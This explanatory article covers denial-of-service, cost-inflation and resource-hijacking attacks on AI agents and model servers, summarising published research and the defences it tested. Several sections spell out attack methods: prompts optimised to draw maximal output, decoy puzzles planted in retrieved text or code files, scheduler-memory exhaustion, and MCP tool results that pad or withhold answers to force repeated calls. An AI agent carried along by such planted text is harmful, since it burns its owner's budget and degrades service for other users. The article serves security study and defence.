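# Denial of service and resource hijacking against AI agents and their evaluation systems

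## The parts of an agent system and what it costs to overload them

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads a task, requests an action, such as a web search or a shell command, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, research questions, operate websites and handle office work. Agents depend on costly resources: graphics processors (GPUs) for the model, servers for the tools, databases, outside services that charge per call, and systems that record and test what the agent does.

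An attacker can harm the owner of an agent system by using up its computing resources, without stealing a document or corrupting an answer. The agent may become slow or unreachable, or it may keep working while its owner's bill climbs. The attacker may also secretly use those resources for something else. Website operators have dealt with such attacks for decades. Agents make them harder to contain because the amount of work a single request requires varies enormously, and text from strangers that the agent reads during a task can change that amount.

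### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The request first reaches the host, the program that runs the agent's loop. The host builds the model's input from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the history so far and the developer's request. Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a tool server lists its functions and the host sends it calls.

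Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token. (These tokens are unrelated to the "token bucket" used in rate limiting.) Anthropic also bills tool descriptions as input and charges separately for some tools it runs itself, such as web search. The host usually does little computing itself, so when overloaded it runs out of money or reaches the model provider's limit on how much an account may send in a given period.

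The host sends the assembled input to a model server, where GPU time and GPU memory are scarce. The memory holds the model's intermediate results for every request in progress, known as the KV cache. The server returns either a final answer or a tool call, which asks the host to run an outside function and return the result. In this case the model asks to run the test suite, and the host starts it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that needs processor time and ordinary memory. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instrumented ten agent applications and found a median peak memory use of about 0.8 GB per sandbox, but one session reached 28 GB while compiling code and running tests. An operator who provisions for the median won't have enough memory for many sessions like that one.

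Next the agent looks up the project's documentation in a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. The database mostly needs memory. It also accepts a limited number of connections at once, so a few slow queries can keep everyone else waiting.

The host appends each result to the history and calls the model again. According to *SAGA* (2026), a paper on scheduling agent work across GPUs, the input typically starts at 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and grows to between 16,000 and 128,000 on complex tasks. In controlled experiments by Chang and colleagues, 4,641 user requests led to 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls, or about 14 model calls and 25 tool calls per request.

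The host also writes every step to a log, which uses disk space and, with a commercial logging service, costs money by volume. An evaluator may then read the log, or the task may have come from an evaluation harness, which is software that gives a model test tasks, runs its actions and scores the results. Evaluators need sandboxes and often model calls of their own, so they can run short of all the same resources as the agent. Their owners usually need the results by a deadline, such as a release date.

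Which of these parts fails first depends on the application. In half of the ten applications that Chang and colleagues studied, tools and environments took at least as much time as the model. For an agent that operates a graphical desktop, the desktop sandbox accounted for over 70% of execution time. For one that runs machine-learning experiments, GPU-equipped sandboxes made up more than 99% of the estimated cost, and a rented sandbox still costs money while the agent waits for its model. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) describes a question-answering pipeline in which document retrieval on the CPU took 81 to 83% of the total time. The hardware also matters. In another application, a machine with a better GPU reduced the model's share of the time from about 88% to 77%, so the tools accounted for more of the delay. Buying faster GPUs can therefore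 shift the weak point to another part of the system without removing it.

### Why a short request can cause a long computation

A model server handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel, which suits a GPU well. During decode, it produces output tokens one at a time, since each depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPU has to read the model's weights and the request's whole KV cache from memory again. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that a server decoding for a single user does about one arithmetic operation per byte it moves, while Nvidia's H100 GPU needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

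Generating an output token (decode) takes far more energy than processing an input token (prefill). *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) measured two small models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on an A100 GPU. With a 1,000-token input on vLLM, a widely used serving program, one output token took about 850 times the energy of one input token, so two output tokens used more energy than the entire prompt. On a simpler serving program, the ratio was about 155 for one of the models. The ratio was lower because that program used about nine times as much energy per token as vLLM for prefill, but 1.5 to 2.6 times as much for decode.

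Prices reflect only a small part of this difference. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, five times as much. This is probably partly because Ruf and Detyniecki ran one request at a time, whereas a commercial server decodes for many users in a batch and reads the weights once for all of them. In the same price list, input that the server has already processed and kept costs $0.20 per million tokens. An agent that resends a 100,000-token history therefore pays 2 cents if the server still holds it and 80 cents if it does not.

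Batching helps less as requests get longer, because each request has its own KV cache and nobody else can share the reading of it. The size of that cache is easy to calculate:

KV bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the two sets of numbers, keys and values, that the model stores for each token. Llama-3-70B, an older open model, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, Singh calculates that it stores 327,680 bytes per token. A request of 128,000 tokens then fills 42 GB, over half the memory of an 80 GB H100. Later designs store less per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Chang and colleagues measured a cache of up to 11 GB for a single coding session on DeepSeek-V4.

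*Stream2LLM* (2026) explains that when this memory runs out, the server must either serve fewer requests at a time or evict one in progress. One user's long request therefore slows down other users' requests. Agents complicate scheduling further because the server must either keep or drop an agent's cache while a tool runs, and the tool's running time isn't known in advance. *SAGA* treats this as the central scheduling problem. Keeping the cache during a slow tool call ties up GPU memory while no GPU is computing for that agent, but dropping it means redoing the prefill later.

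A server can't tell in advance how much computation a request will need. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a model generates text until it produces a special stop token, whose position is unknown beforehand. "Summarise this contract" may need 200 tokens of output, while a one-line puzzle may need 20,000 from a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate working before it answers. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites evidence that such models can write long, redundant reasoning even for 2 + 3. Providers limit the output length of each call. But an agent makes many calls, and the host resends the history each time, so total input can grow with the square of the number of turns.

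Even a large AI company can underestimate how much computing power its model will need. Zhang and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model launched in January 2025. They say that heavy traffic from ordinary users, together with such an underestimate, saturated the available computing power and disrupted the service.

### Three aims an attacker can have

Denial of service means making a system slow or unavailable to its legitimate users. Denial of wallet means driving up the bill of a victim who pays by use, whether or not the service fails. Resource hijacking means using someone else's computing power, model access or storage for one's own purposes. These definitions depend on what the attacker wants, and three cases show how much that helps a defender.

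An attacker can flood a company's public support agent with ordinary questions. If the company runs a fixed number of GPUs, the queue lengthens and customers give up. If its cloud account adds servers automatically, customers may notice nothing, but the company gets a larger bill. The traffic is identical in both cases, and the attacker may not know how the company has set up its servers. Whether the flood is denial of service or denial of wallet depends on the attacker's intention, which the company can only guess.

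Stealing an API key, the secret a program uses to draw on a paid account, is usually resource hijacking, because the thief wants the model's output for personal use or resale. When the stolen resource is access to a language model, this is called LLMjacking. The owner still gets the bill, and once the thief has used up the account's allowance, the owner's own agents may be refused service, which amounts to an outage. A thief with a grudge could also use the key only to run up the bill, which would make the theft a means of denial of wallet.

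In the third case there is no attacker. For example, an agent may spend all night retrying a command that always fails. Zhang and colleagues describe a related fault in agents that operate computers, which can start background processes with no clear condition for ending them. None of the three terms applies, because there is no attacker with an aim. The damage can still be the same as sabotage would cause, and the log may look much like that of an agent that a planted instruction has put in a loop.

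An attacker's aim helps to name an attack and predict what comes next, but it is a poor basis for stopping one. A hijacker gains when the service stays up and the owner suspects nothing, and so has a reason to keep consumption modest, while someone who wants an outage does not. A limit on spending or running time has to act on use, which the operator can measure, and it should stop a loop that runs overnight as surely as a flood of requests.

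### The amplification factor

Researchers usually express the strength of these attacks as an amplification factor, which is the amount of a resource used under attack divided by the amount used in a baseline. The factor means little unless the reader knows which resource was measured and what the baseline was.

An attack's amplification factor depends heavily on which resource is counted, as a made-up example at Claude Fable 5.2 prices shows. An ordinary request has 10,000 fresh input tokens and 500 output tokens, and costs 10 cents. An attack keeps the input at the same length but raises the output to 10,500 tokens, so the request costs 50 cents. The amplification factor is about 2 in total tokens, 5 in money and 21 in output tokens. All three figures are correct, but a paper's abstract would probably give the largest.

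An attack's effect on resource use is best measured against the same agent doing the same task without the attack. A comparison with a chatbot would also count resources that the agent uses anyway. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that a lone coding agent uses about 63 times as much energy per output token as a busy server handling 16 requests a second. Much of that gap comes from the server's efficiency under full load, which a single agent can't match, and from the time the agent spends on tools. Energy use also varies widely by task, from 54 kJ for a problem from an easier set to 313 kJ for a competition mathematics problem and 2,989 kJ for a software-repair task.

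Zhang and colleagues criticize this literature for inconsistent terminology and threat assumptions. Differences in threat assumptions can distort comparisons as badly as differences in baselines. Many of the attacks they review need access to the model's internals, which a customer of a commercial provider does not have. The term "amplification" can also mislead, because in network security it commonly compares the traffic that reaches the victim with the traffic the attacker sent. The amplification factor defined here leaves out the attacker's expenses, so a high value does not show that the attack was cheap.

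### How three catalogues divide the field

Security teams tend to work from published threat catalogues, and the main ones classify these attacks in different ways. MAESTRO, presented in Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) and published through the Cloud Security Alliance, sorts them by where they occur among seven layers of an agent system. It lists denial of service separately for four layers: data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, and evaluation and observability. The evaluation entry concerns an attacker who disrupts testing so that nobody detects compromised behaviour, a motive not singled out in the other catalogues. Resource hijacking appears under infrastructure, with cryptocurrency mining as the example. Huang lists no denial-of-service threat for the foundation model itself. The infrastructure entry can cover the machine the model runs on,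 but a team working through the layers one at a time could easily miss attacks that exploit unpredictable output length.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and sorts by aim. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* entry covers floods of requests, and inputs that demand heavy but useless computation, where the purpose is to degrade or shut down the service. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* entry covers pressure on resources for the sake of financial harm, and MITRE explicitly contrasts it with resource hijacking, where attackers use the resources for their own purposes. Cost Harvesting has three sub-techniques:

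- MITRE's *Excessive Queries*: a great many ordinary requests.
- MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries*: fewer requests, each costly to process, which may be harder to detect and block.
- MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*: planted text that pushes an agent into wasteful tool calls, or into handing tasks to itself over and over.

MITRE notes that excessive queries can also delay the service or take it down for legitimate users, so an analyst who has only traffic records could classify the same incident under either technique.

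OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, groups nearly all of these problems under "unbounded consumption". *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes a weakness in the victim's application that lets users run the model excessively and without control. This leads to denial of service and denial of wallet. It also leads to model theft, in which an attacker copies a model's behaviour by querying it many times, though this has little to do with overload. The 2025 edition ranked unbounded consumption tenth of ten risks.

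OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026. The entry kept its name and rose to sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the ranking method has changed, with a practitioner vote now given three quarters of the weight and 7,714 recorded incidents, new in this edition, given the rest. The higher rank therefore still mostly reflects expert opinion. OWASP also rewrote the entry to focus on attackers who trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". The entry includes attacks that use stolen credentials, so an incident that MITRE would call resource hijacking can fall under unbounded consumption, and a tally under OWASP's heading can't serve as a count of denial-of-service attacks.

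## Requests that make a model server do too much work

A request can follow all of a model server's rules and still require far more computation than its size suggests. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) described what they believed was the first denial-of-service attack on a neural network itself. They noticed that two inputs of the same length can take very different amounts of time and energy to process, and they searched for the slow, energy-intensive ones, which they called sponge examples.

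Inputs of similar length can require very different amounts of work, partly because of how a model splits text into tokens. For example, a 16-letter word takes 4 tokens when spelled correctly and 7 with a single typing mistake, while a 16-character string of letters and slashes takes 16. Some chips also save work by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network takes more work. Sponge examples, which are inputs designed to increase delay and energy use, often raised both by a factor of about 30 in language models, with a weaker effect on image models. A 50-character input to Microsoft Azure's translation service raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

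### Prompts that delay the end of an answer

A translation is usually about as long as the original, but a chatbot's answer has no natural length. Later attacks therefore try to make the answer as long as possible. In symbols, the attacker wants to

maximise E[L(x)] over all prompts x of k tokens

Here L(x) is the number of tokens the model generates in reply to x, up to the server's limit. E is the average over repeated tries, since the model's output is partly random.

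How an attacker searches for such a prompt depends on what they can see. In the white-box case they have the model's weights, and can calculate how a small change to the prompt alters the chance that the model will stop. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, built their attack, Engorgio, this way. Such calculations need quantities that vary smoothly, and words don't. Engorgio gets around this by treating each position in the text as a weighted blend of every token in the vocabulary. Over at most 300 steps it adjusts the weights to minimise

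(sum of the stop token's probability at every position) + λ × (how badly the text fits the model's own predictions)

λ balances the two terms. The second term makes the model more likely to continue along the endless path the search found when given only the opening. The attacker then uses the most heavily weighted tokens of that opening, 32 by default, as the prompt.

Dong and colleagues tried Engorgio on 13 open models. On Samantha, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, the average output length rose from 314 tokens to 3,952 when the output limit was 4,096, and from 232 to 944 when the limit was 1,024. The amplification factor was therefore about 13 or about 4, depending on the limit the operator chose. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, notes that across the literature, when an attack runs to the output limit, its factor is mostly that limit divided by the length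 of a normal answer.

Engorgio's success depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On another chatbot, StableLM, 98% of attempts reached the limit at a temperature of 0.1, but only 33% did at 0.7. Putting a plain request for a long answer before the optimised text raised the rate at 0.7 to 83%.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send text and read the reply. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes one called AutoDoS, which uses another language model to break a broad question into a tree of sub-questions. It then keeps rewriting the instructions until the target answers nearly all the sub-questions at length. The prompt also asks for a modest word count, which makes the target more likely to accept the task, even though the detail requested needs far more words. The finished prompt looks like a request from a demanding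 but honest user.

AutoDoS prompts made GPT-4o produce its maximum output of 16,384 tokens and several other models produce their maximum of 8,192. The abstract reports a slowdown of more than 250 times, based on a simulated server running the model Ministral, where latency rose from 0.6 to 147 seconds. The paper also reports that a normal user's total access time rose 18-fold, from 15.4 to 277 seconds. Prompts prepared on one model usually worked on others, though one prepared on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made GPT-4o-mini produce only 10 tokens.

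### Decoy problems that lengthen hidden reasoning

Engorgio and AutoDoS require the attacker to send the prompt. An agent also reads web pages and files written by strangers, and *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) plants a puzzle in such a text, along with a plausible reason for solving it. The model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual, but whoever runs the application pays for the extra reasoning.

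This attacker has a different optimisation problem:

maximise E[R(q, z)] over altered texts z, while the answer to q stays about the same

An attacker can sometimes make a model use more reasoning tokens by choosing a puzzle that people find easier. On average across three reasoning models, a Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a model backtracks most often when it can check each small step.

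A program searches for puzzles that make the target model produce more reasoning tokens. Because the number of tokens varies from one try to the next, the program tries each puzzle several times. A language model then writes new variants of the puzzles that scored well.

A planted puzzle made OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, use 7,150 reasoning tokens instead of 570 on one set of questions, and 7,440 instead of 160 on another. The increase was 13-fold on the first set and 46-fold on the second, mainly because the second set took fewer tokens to answer normally. Accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points, but Claude 3.7's score on a set of murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%, so users might sometimes notice.

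Kumar and colleagues also planted puzzles in the files that coding agents read. Average reasoning rose by up to 2.8 times for Claude Code, 4.3 times for Codex and 12.7 times for OpenCode running the model Kimi K2.6. The abstract gives a maximum of 17 times, which doesn't match the results. All three agents still passed every test of the code they wrote. Newer models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. These are totals, so part of the increase may come from newer models reasoning longer about everything.

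An attacker who can query a reasoning model directly has less need for a clever way to search for prompts. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes a model trained to write short puzzles that draw long replies, averaging 18,759 tokens. Puzzles from a model without that training drew 12,201. Problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, drew 12,338 reasoning tokens, so the trained model's puzzles drew only about 50% more tokens than copied exam questions.

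### ThinkTrap: an attack within strict request limits

In *ThinkTrap*, presented at the network security conference NDSS in February 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker could do with an ordinary customer account limited to ten requests a minute. The attacker can see only the text the model returns, not its weights or word probabilities, and must pay for every token used in the search for an attack.

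The main obstacle to finding prompts that draw long replies is the number of possible prompts. Models represent each token as a long list of numbers, called its embedding, so a 100-token prompt to a large Llama model has more than 400,000 numbers to adjust, far too many for trial and error. ThinkTrap adjusts only 20 numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into embeddings for a 20-token prompt. Because the target's embeddings are secret, ThinkTrap uses those of a public model and picks the nearest real token for each position. It then sends the prompt and counts the tokens in the reply. After each round of candidate prompts, the search moves towards those that drew the longest replies.

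In June and July 2025, Li and colleagues tested ThinkTrap on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and one listed as GPT-o4. They reached the models through a service that forwards requests to many providers, and capped replies at 4,096 tokens. ThinkTrap drew longer replies than four earlier methods on seven of the eight models. On Llama 3.2, sponge examples did better when the search budget was very small. For four models, a search using 10,000 tokens was enough to find a prompt whose reply reached the cap. The others needed up to 100,000 tokens, which cost about 44 cents on GPT-o4.

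The prompts did not transfer well between models. Those made for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs usually drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models, though they worked much better on models trained on the same DeepSeek data. An attacker would therefore usually need to run a new search for each target, but each search would take little compute.

Li and colleagues measured lost capacity only on servers they controlled and did not try to slow down any commercial service. They report that throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal and that delays grew up to 100 times. In the introduction, they attribute these results to five requests a minute on a server with 16 Ascend accelerators, but the experiments they describe in detail used ten requests a minute on two other machines.

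One of those machines had four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards and ran an 8-billion-parameter model with replies limited to 32,768 tokens. Each prompt took about four minutes to process. By Little's law in queueing theory, the average number of requests in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request stays. If ten requests arrive each minute and each stays four minutes, an average of 40 are in progress at once. If each stayed five seconds, the average would be below one. A limit on requests per minute controls only how often requests arrive, so the attacker can still control how long each one stays.

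After 80 prompts, memory use on the busiest card had risen from under 4 GB to 8 GB, and many requests failed or timed out. The server was small, though, and ran the model through Transformers, a general-purpose library, rather than a dedicated serving program such as vLLM. The choice of serving program can greatly change how much these requests affect other users.

### How long requests block short ones

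With static batching, the server runs a group of requests together until the longest has finished, so one endless answer delays the whole group. Modern serving programs use continuous batching, which lets the server replace finished requests with waiting ones after every token. A long request then occupies one place in the batch while short requests use the others.

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects other users. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on vLLM with batches of 16. Even when 50 to 75% of requests came from a strong long-output attack, normal users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for the first token. Each later token took about 7% longer because the GPU had more KV cache to read.

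This protection fails when the GPU's memory fills up. At 327,680 bytes per token, the figure calculated earlier for Llama-3-70B, a request of 60,000 tokens needs

327,680 × 60,000 ≈ 19.7 billion bytes, or 19.7 GB

Suppose a server has four 80 GB GPUs and allots 90% of their memory, 288 GB, to this model. The weights take about 140 GB, which leaves 148 GB for KV caches. This fits about 450 requests of 1,000 tokens each, but only seven requests of 60,000 tokens each.

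Once the memory is full, new requests have to wait. Many servers admit requests strictly in order of arrival. If the next request in line needs 10 GB and only 5 GB is free, a one-line question behind it also has to wait, even though it would fit. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking.

Running requests also need more memory with every token they produce. When memory runs out, the server evicts one of them. It either copies that request's KV cache to ordinary memory, or deletes the cache and later recomputes it from the text. Both take more work for longer requests, but an attacker may need only a few extra tokens to trigger an eviction.

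Wang and colleagues designed an attack on the scheduler, called Fill and Squeeze, that exploits these two effects. The attacker first sends requests that produce long answers until the memory is nearly full. They then switch to shorter, cheaper requests that keep it at the limit, so the server repeatedly evicts and restores other users' work. The attacker can estimate how full the memory is from the speed of their own answers, which arrive more slowly as the caches grow.

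In tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks on vLLM with its default settings raised the average wait for a first token from 0.15 to 11 seconds with Qwen3-8B, and from 0.13 to 98 seconds with Gemma3-12B. Each attack used less than a dollar's worth of tokens at the prices the researchers assumed. In tests that imitated real traffic, the attack cost 40% less at busy times, when ordinary users had already filled much of the memory.

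The paper's results don't clearly support its claim that earlier long-output attacks are largely ineffective. One such attack, ExtendAttack, raised the wait on a DeepSeek model from 0.08 to 13 seconds without tracking the scheduler, while Fill and Squeeze with plain-text prompts reached only 5 seconds. The server evicted requests 773 times during the ExtendAttack runs, so its memory had evidently filled up anyway. A deliberate attack on the scheduler is usually cheaper, but long answers alone can cause long waits if the requests arrive fast enough.

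These main results come from a single GPU with 48 GB of memory. Spreading the model over four GPUs greatly reduced the delays, and the attack no longer worked with eight. An attacker on a large commercial service would also have to get their requests onto the same machines as the victims'. Wang and colleagues leave tests at a much larger scale to future work.

Customers can also compete for the memory in which a server keeps KV caches between requests. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) considers a customer who fills this shared memory and pushes out other customers' entries, so the server must process their histories again. The proposed defence, PrefixShield, records which group of customers caused the memory pressure, while still letting anyone borrow idle memory.

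A similar problem can arise before a request reaches the model server. Many companies use a gateway, a program that distributes requests among several copies of a model and temporarily stops using any copy that has reached its limit. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) describes a test in which each customer could send 15 requests a minute, but the main group of copies could accept only 12 in total. After one customer sent 14, the gateway sent another customer's single request to a server in Europe instead of the United States, where it would normally have gone. The test used simulated models, but the paper also reports rerouting and refusals with real ones.

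### Output caps, prompt filters and length prediction

The simplest defence is to limit the length of each answer. In ThinkTrap's tests on the four-card server, a cap of 1,024 tokens made hardly any difference, and even with a cap of 256 the service slowed down badly. Only a cap of 128 kept it stable. These results probably reflect the capacity of that server more than the value of output caps in general. Ten answers of 256 tokens a minute come to just 43 tokens a second, and ten honest users a minute who each wanted a couple of paragraphs would have produced the same load.

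On a server with more capacity, a cap does limit the damage from each request, as the two results for Samantha suggest. But it is hard to choose a cap that leaves room for legitimate work. A cap of 8,192 tokens would cut off many reasoning models partway through an AIME problem, and the user would pay for the reasoning without getting an answer.

An output cap also leaves the input unlimited. A 60,000-token document with a one-line answer still needs 19.7 GB of cache on Llama-3-70B. To protect the cache, an operator has to limit the total number of tokens each customer has in it at one time, including both prompts and answers. Wang and colleagues argue that such a quota would stop any single customer from filling the cache, if the operator can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

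Prompt filters try to detect attacks before the model runs. A common kind measures perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. White-box searches tend to produce gibberish with very high perplexity. But honest users also send odd text, and Dong and colleagues found that a filter strict enough to stop Engorgio rejected an unacceptable number of normal requests. Perplexity filters also miss AutoDoS and the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze, because both use ordinary sentences.

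Filters that look for malicious instructions do no better against decoy problems, since the puzzles contain no such instructions. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source detectors, and none flagged their attack. They also had GPT-4o remove irrelevant material from the retrieved text. When the puzzle was closely integrated into that text, the filtering eliminated the extra reasoning but roughly halved the accuracy of the answers.

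Paraphrasing the retrieved text worked better than suggested by the paper's overall conclusion that the defences it tested were largely ineffective. Without a defence, a general-purpose puzzle raised the amount of reasoning to about six times its normal level. With paraphrasing, reasoning fell to half the normal level for that puzzle and was 1.5 times normal for a puzzle tailored to the text. Accuracy under attack with paraphrasing was 40 to 50%, compared with 60% with neither an attack nor a defence. Paraphrasing also requires an extra model call for every document, which adds to the bill the operator is trying to limit.

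A server can also monitor an answer as the model generates it. Li and colleagues tested a detector that stops a request when the same four-token sequences keep recurring. It postponed the collapse by only a few dozen prompts, because the answers ThinkTrap triggers repeat ideas more than exact wording. Checking every answer also slowed the server from the start.

A scheduler can instead use a small model to predict how long each answer will be, then serve the requests with the shortest predictions first. This keeps quick questions from waiting behind long jobs, as long as the predictions are right. *Jumping the Line* (2026) is about exploiting these predictions. A request with a long answer would move ahead of shorter ones if the model underestimated its length. Even when the predictions are right, an honest user with a long proof to check may wait the longest. A scheduler can avoid prediction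 by limiting how many tokens a request may generate before it returns to the queue. A limit of 1,024 tokens kept Li and colleagues' server running against a single attacker, but it slowed legitimate long answers and left the server vulnerable to several attackers at once.

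## Tool results that keep an agent spending

An attacker who controls a tool's results can make them longer or give the agent reasons to keep making calls. Extra calls usually do more damage, and a cap on the length of each answer does not limit the number of answers. The host normally resends the whole history with each model call, so anything a tool returns early in a task is billed again with every later call.

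### Why one result appears on the bill many times

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of P tokens, which covers its instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's task. After each model call, the host runs one tool and adds its result, T tokens long, to the history. The first call then has P tokens of input, the second has P + T, the third has P + 2T, and so on. Because 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) equals N(N − 1)/2, the total over N calls is

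total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

If an agent has a 2,000-token prompt and receives a 5,000-token tool result after each model call, ten calls use 10 × 2,000 + 45 × 5,000 = 245,000 input tokens, and twenty use 20 × 2,000 + 190 × 5,000 = 990,000. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the input because the model rereads the prompt and all earlier results on each call. In the twenty-call session, the model reads the first result 19 times, so that result alone accounts for 95,000 input tokens.

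*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and reports a small experiment that shows the rereading directly. An agent looked up a three-page document with a tool whose name, description and arguments never changed. When the tool added 400 tokens of padding to its first result only, each of the next three model calls carried 404 to 407 extra tokens. When it padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. When the host deleted the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared. The agent found the right document in all eight sessions, but the token comparison excludes two that had irregular usage counts.

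The formula assumes that the host keeps every result in full, that all results have the same length and that each model call leads to one tool call. It leaves out the model's own messages, which also join the history, so real totals tend to be higher. It stops applying once the history fills the model's context window, because the host must then shorten the history or end the run. Some providers store the conversation so the host doesn't have to resend it, but the model still processes the earlier results and the provider can still charge for them.

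Prompt caching makes rereading cheaper without reducing the number of tokens. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, the 990,000 input tokens from twenty calls cost $7.92 without caching. With perfect caching, the server processes 97,000 of them as new text, for 78 cents, and rereads the other 893,000 at the cached price, for 18 cents. The total is about 95 cents, compared with 42 cents for ten calls, so doubling the calls raises the bill 2.3 times. The cost of rereading still grows quadratically, and with these numbers it overtakes the cost of the new text after about 80 calls. Perfect caching requires the server to hold the history between calls and the host to leave the earlier text unchanged.

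### Padded results from a tool the owner already trusts

The main attack in *Persistent Billable State* comes through a remote service that the agent's owner has already approved. The attacker can rewrite the service's results, but not the user's task, the host's settings or the list of tools. Checking which tools an agent may use does not stop the attack, because the agent is calling the tool it is supposed to call.

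Zhang and colleagues tried six versions of the attack. The simplest returned padding and a request for another call. Others changed the format of the padding, spread the requests over several tools, asked the model for long written analyses, or started with small results and enlarged them later. The version that used several tools also altered the tool descriptions, so it needed more access than the others.

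Across 243 sessions with six model families, the largest session was an attack on Mistral-Large that used 14,293 times as many input tokens as its own first call. Any session with more than one call exceeds its first call, and harmless sessions typically reached 24 to 55 times the first call on five of the six families. The typical harmless figure on Mistral-Large was 24, so the attack's multiple was about 600 times as large. This comparison is rough because the harmless sessions had a different task.

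The attack also failed fairly often. With Llama-3.3-70B, all nine sessions with plain padding ended within two turns, and the typical ratio of total input to first-call input was slightly lower than in harmless sessions. Padding that started small worked better on that model, and the median session used 113 times the input of its first call. Across models and attack versions, total input was strongly correlated with the number of turns (0.79).

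The damage in dollars was modest. The average attacked session cost 82 cents and the worst $3.40, while the most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost 2.5 cents. These figures are based on the full list price for all input, with no caching discount. A company running one such task a day would hardly notice the cost, but one running 100,000 could lose $82,000 a day at the average cost if every session were attacked.

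Most of the added cost comes from the number of turns. Zhang and colleagues compared attacked and harmless sessions of exactly four turns each, counting cached input at its lower price. Plain padding raised the cost by only 25% on one provider and 31% on another. Padding that started small made no difference to the cost on one provider and coincided with a 12% lower cost on the other.

#### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

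The host could save money by discarding old results. To test how this would affect the agent's work, Zhang and colleagues ran the same 24 tasks, 12 of each of two kinds, under three rules on two providers. The host kept every result in full, replaced old results with a short note that something had been there, or replaced them with a brief summary of the facts. Ordinary code generated the summaries, so they needed no extra model call.

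In the first kind of task, each new result repeated the facts from earlier ones, so the agent did not need the old results. On Groq, keeping them all cost 22% more than deleting them and 21% more than summarising them. On Mistral, it cost 36% and 30% more. Compared with deleting, keeping everything used 38% more input tokens on Groq and 46% more on Mistral. Cost rose less than token use, probably because some of the repeated text qualified for the cached price.

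In the second kind of task, each step returned a different fact that the agent needed at the end. With old results deleted, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks on each provider. With summaries, it completed 10 on one provider and 11 on the other, about as many as with the full history, and at lower cost. But the sessions were short, the typical saving was about a hundredth of a cent per session, and the researchers had designed the tasks so that the necessary facts were easy to identify. A host that has to summarise arbitrary web pages could easily discard something the agent needs ten steps later.

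The host is the natural place for such a rule because it controls what the model receives. Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's official Python SDK, who closed the report because they considered the host application responsible for limiting what it feeds back to the model.

### Tools that withhold the answer

An attacker can also make a tool withhold its result until the agent has made several long calls. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) did this by modifying MCP servers. The agent had to make the calls in the right order and include a long list as an argument in each one. If it abbreviated the list, the server responded with a request to try again. After the last valid call, the server returned the correct, unmodified result, and the agent answered the user as usual.

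The attacker in this study controls the text of one tool server and cannot see inside the model or change the user's question. A search program edits the server's text to solve

maximise E[C] over possible texts, subject to Pr(task succeeds) ≥ p

Here C is the number of tokens the model writes over the whole task, and p is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries small edits, records which branches have gone well, and mostly explores those while still trying some neglected ones. It first looks for edits that make the agent make repeated calls, then for edits that make each call longer.

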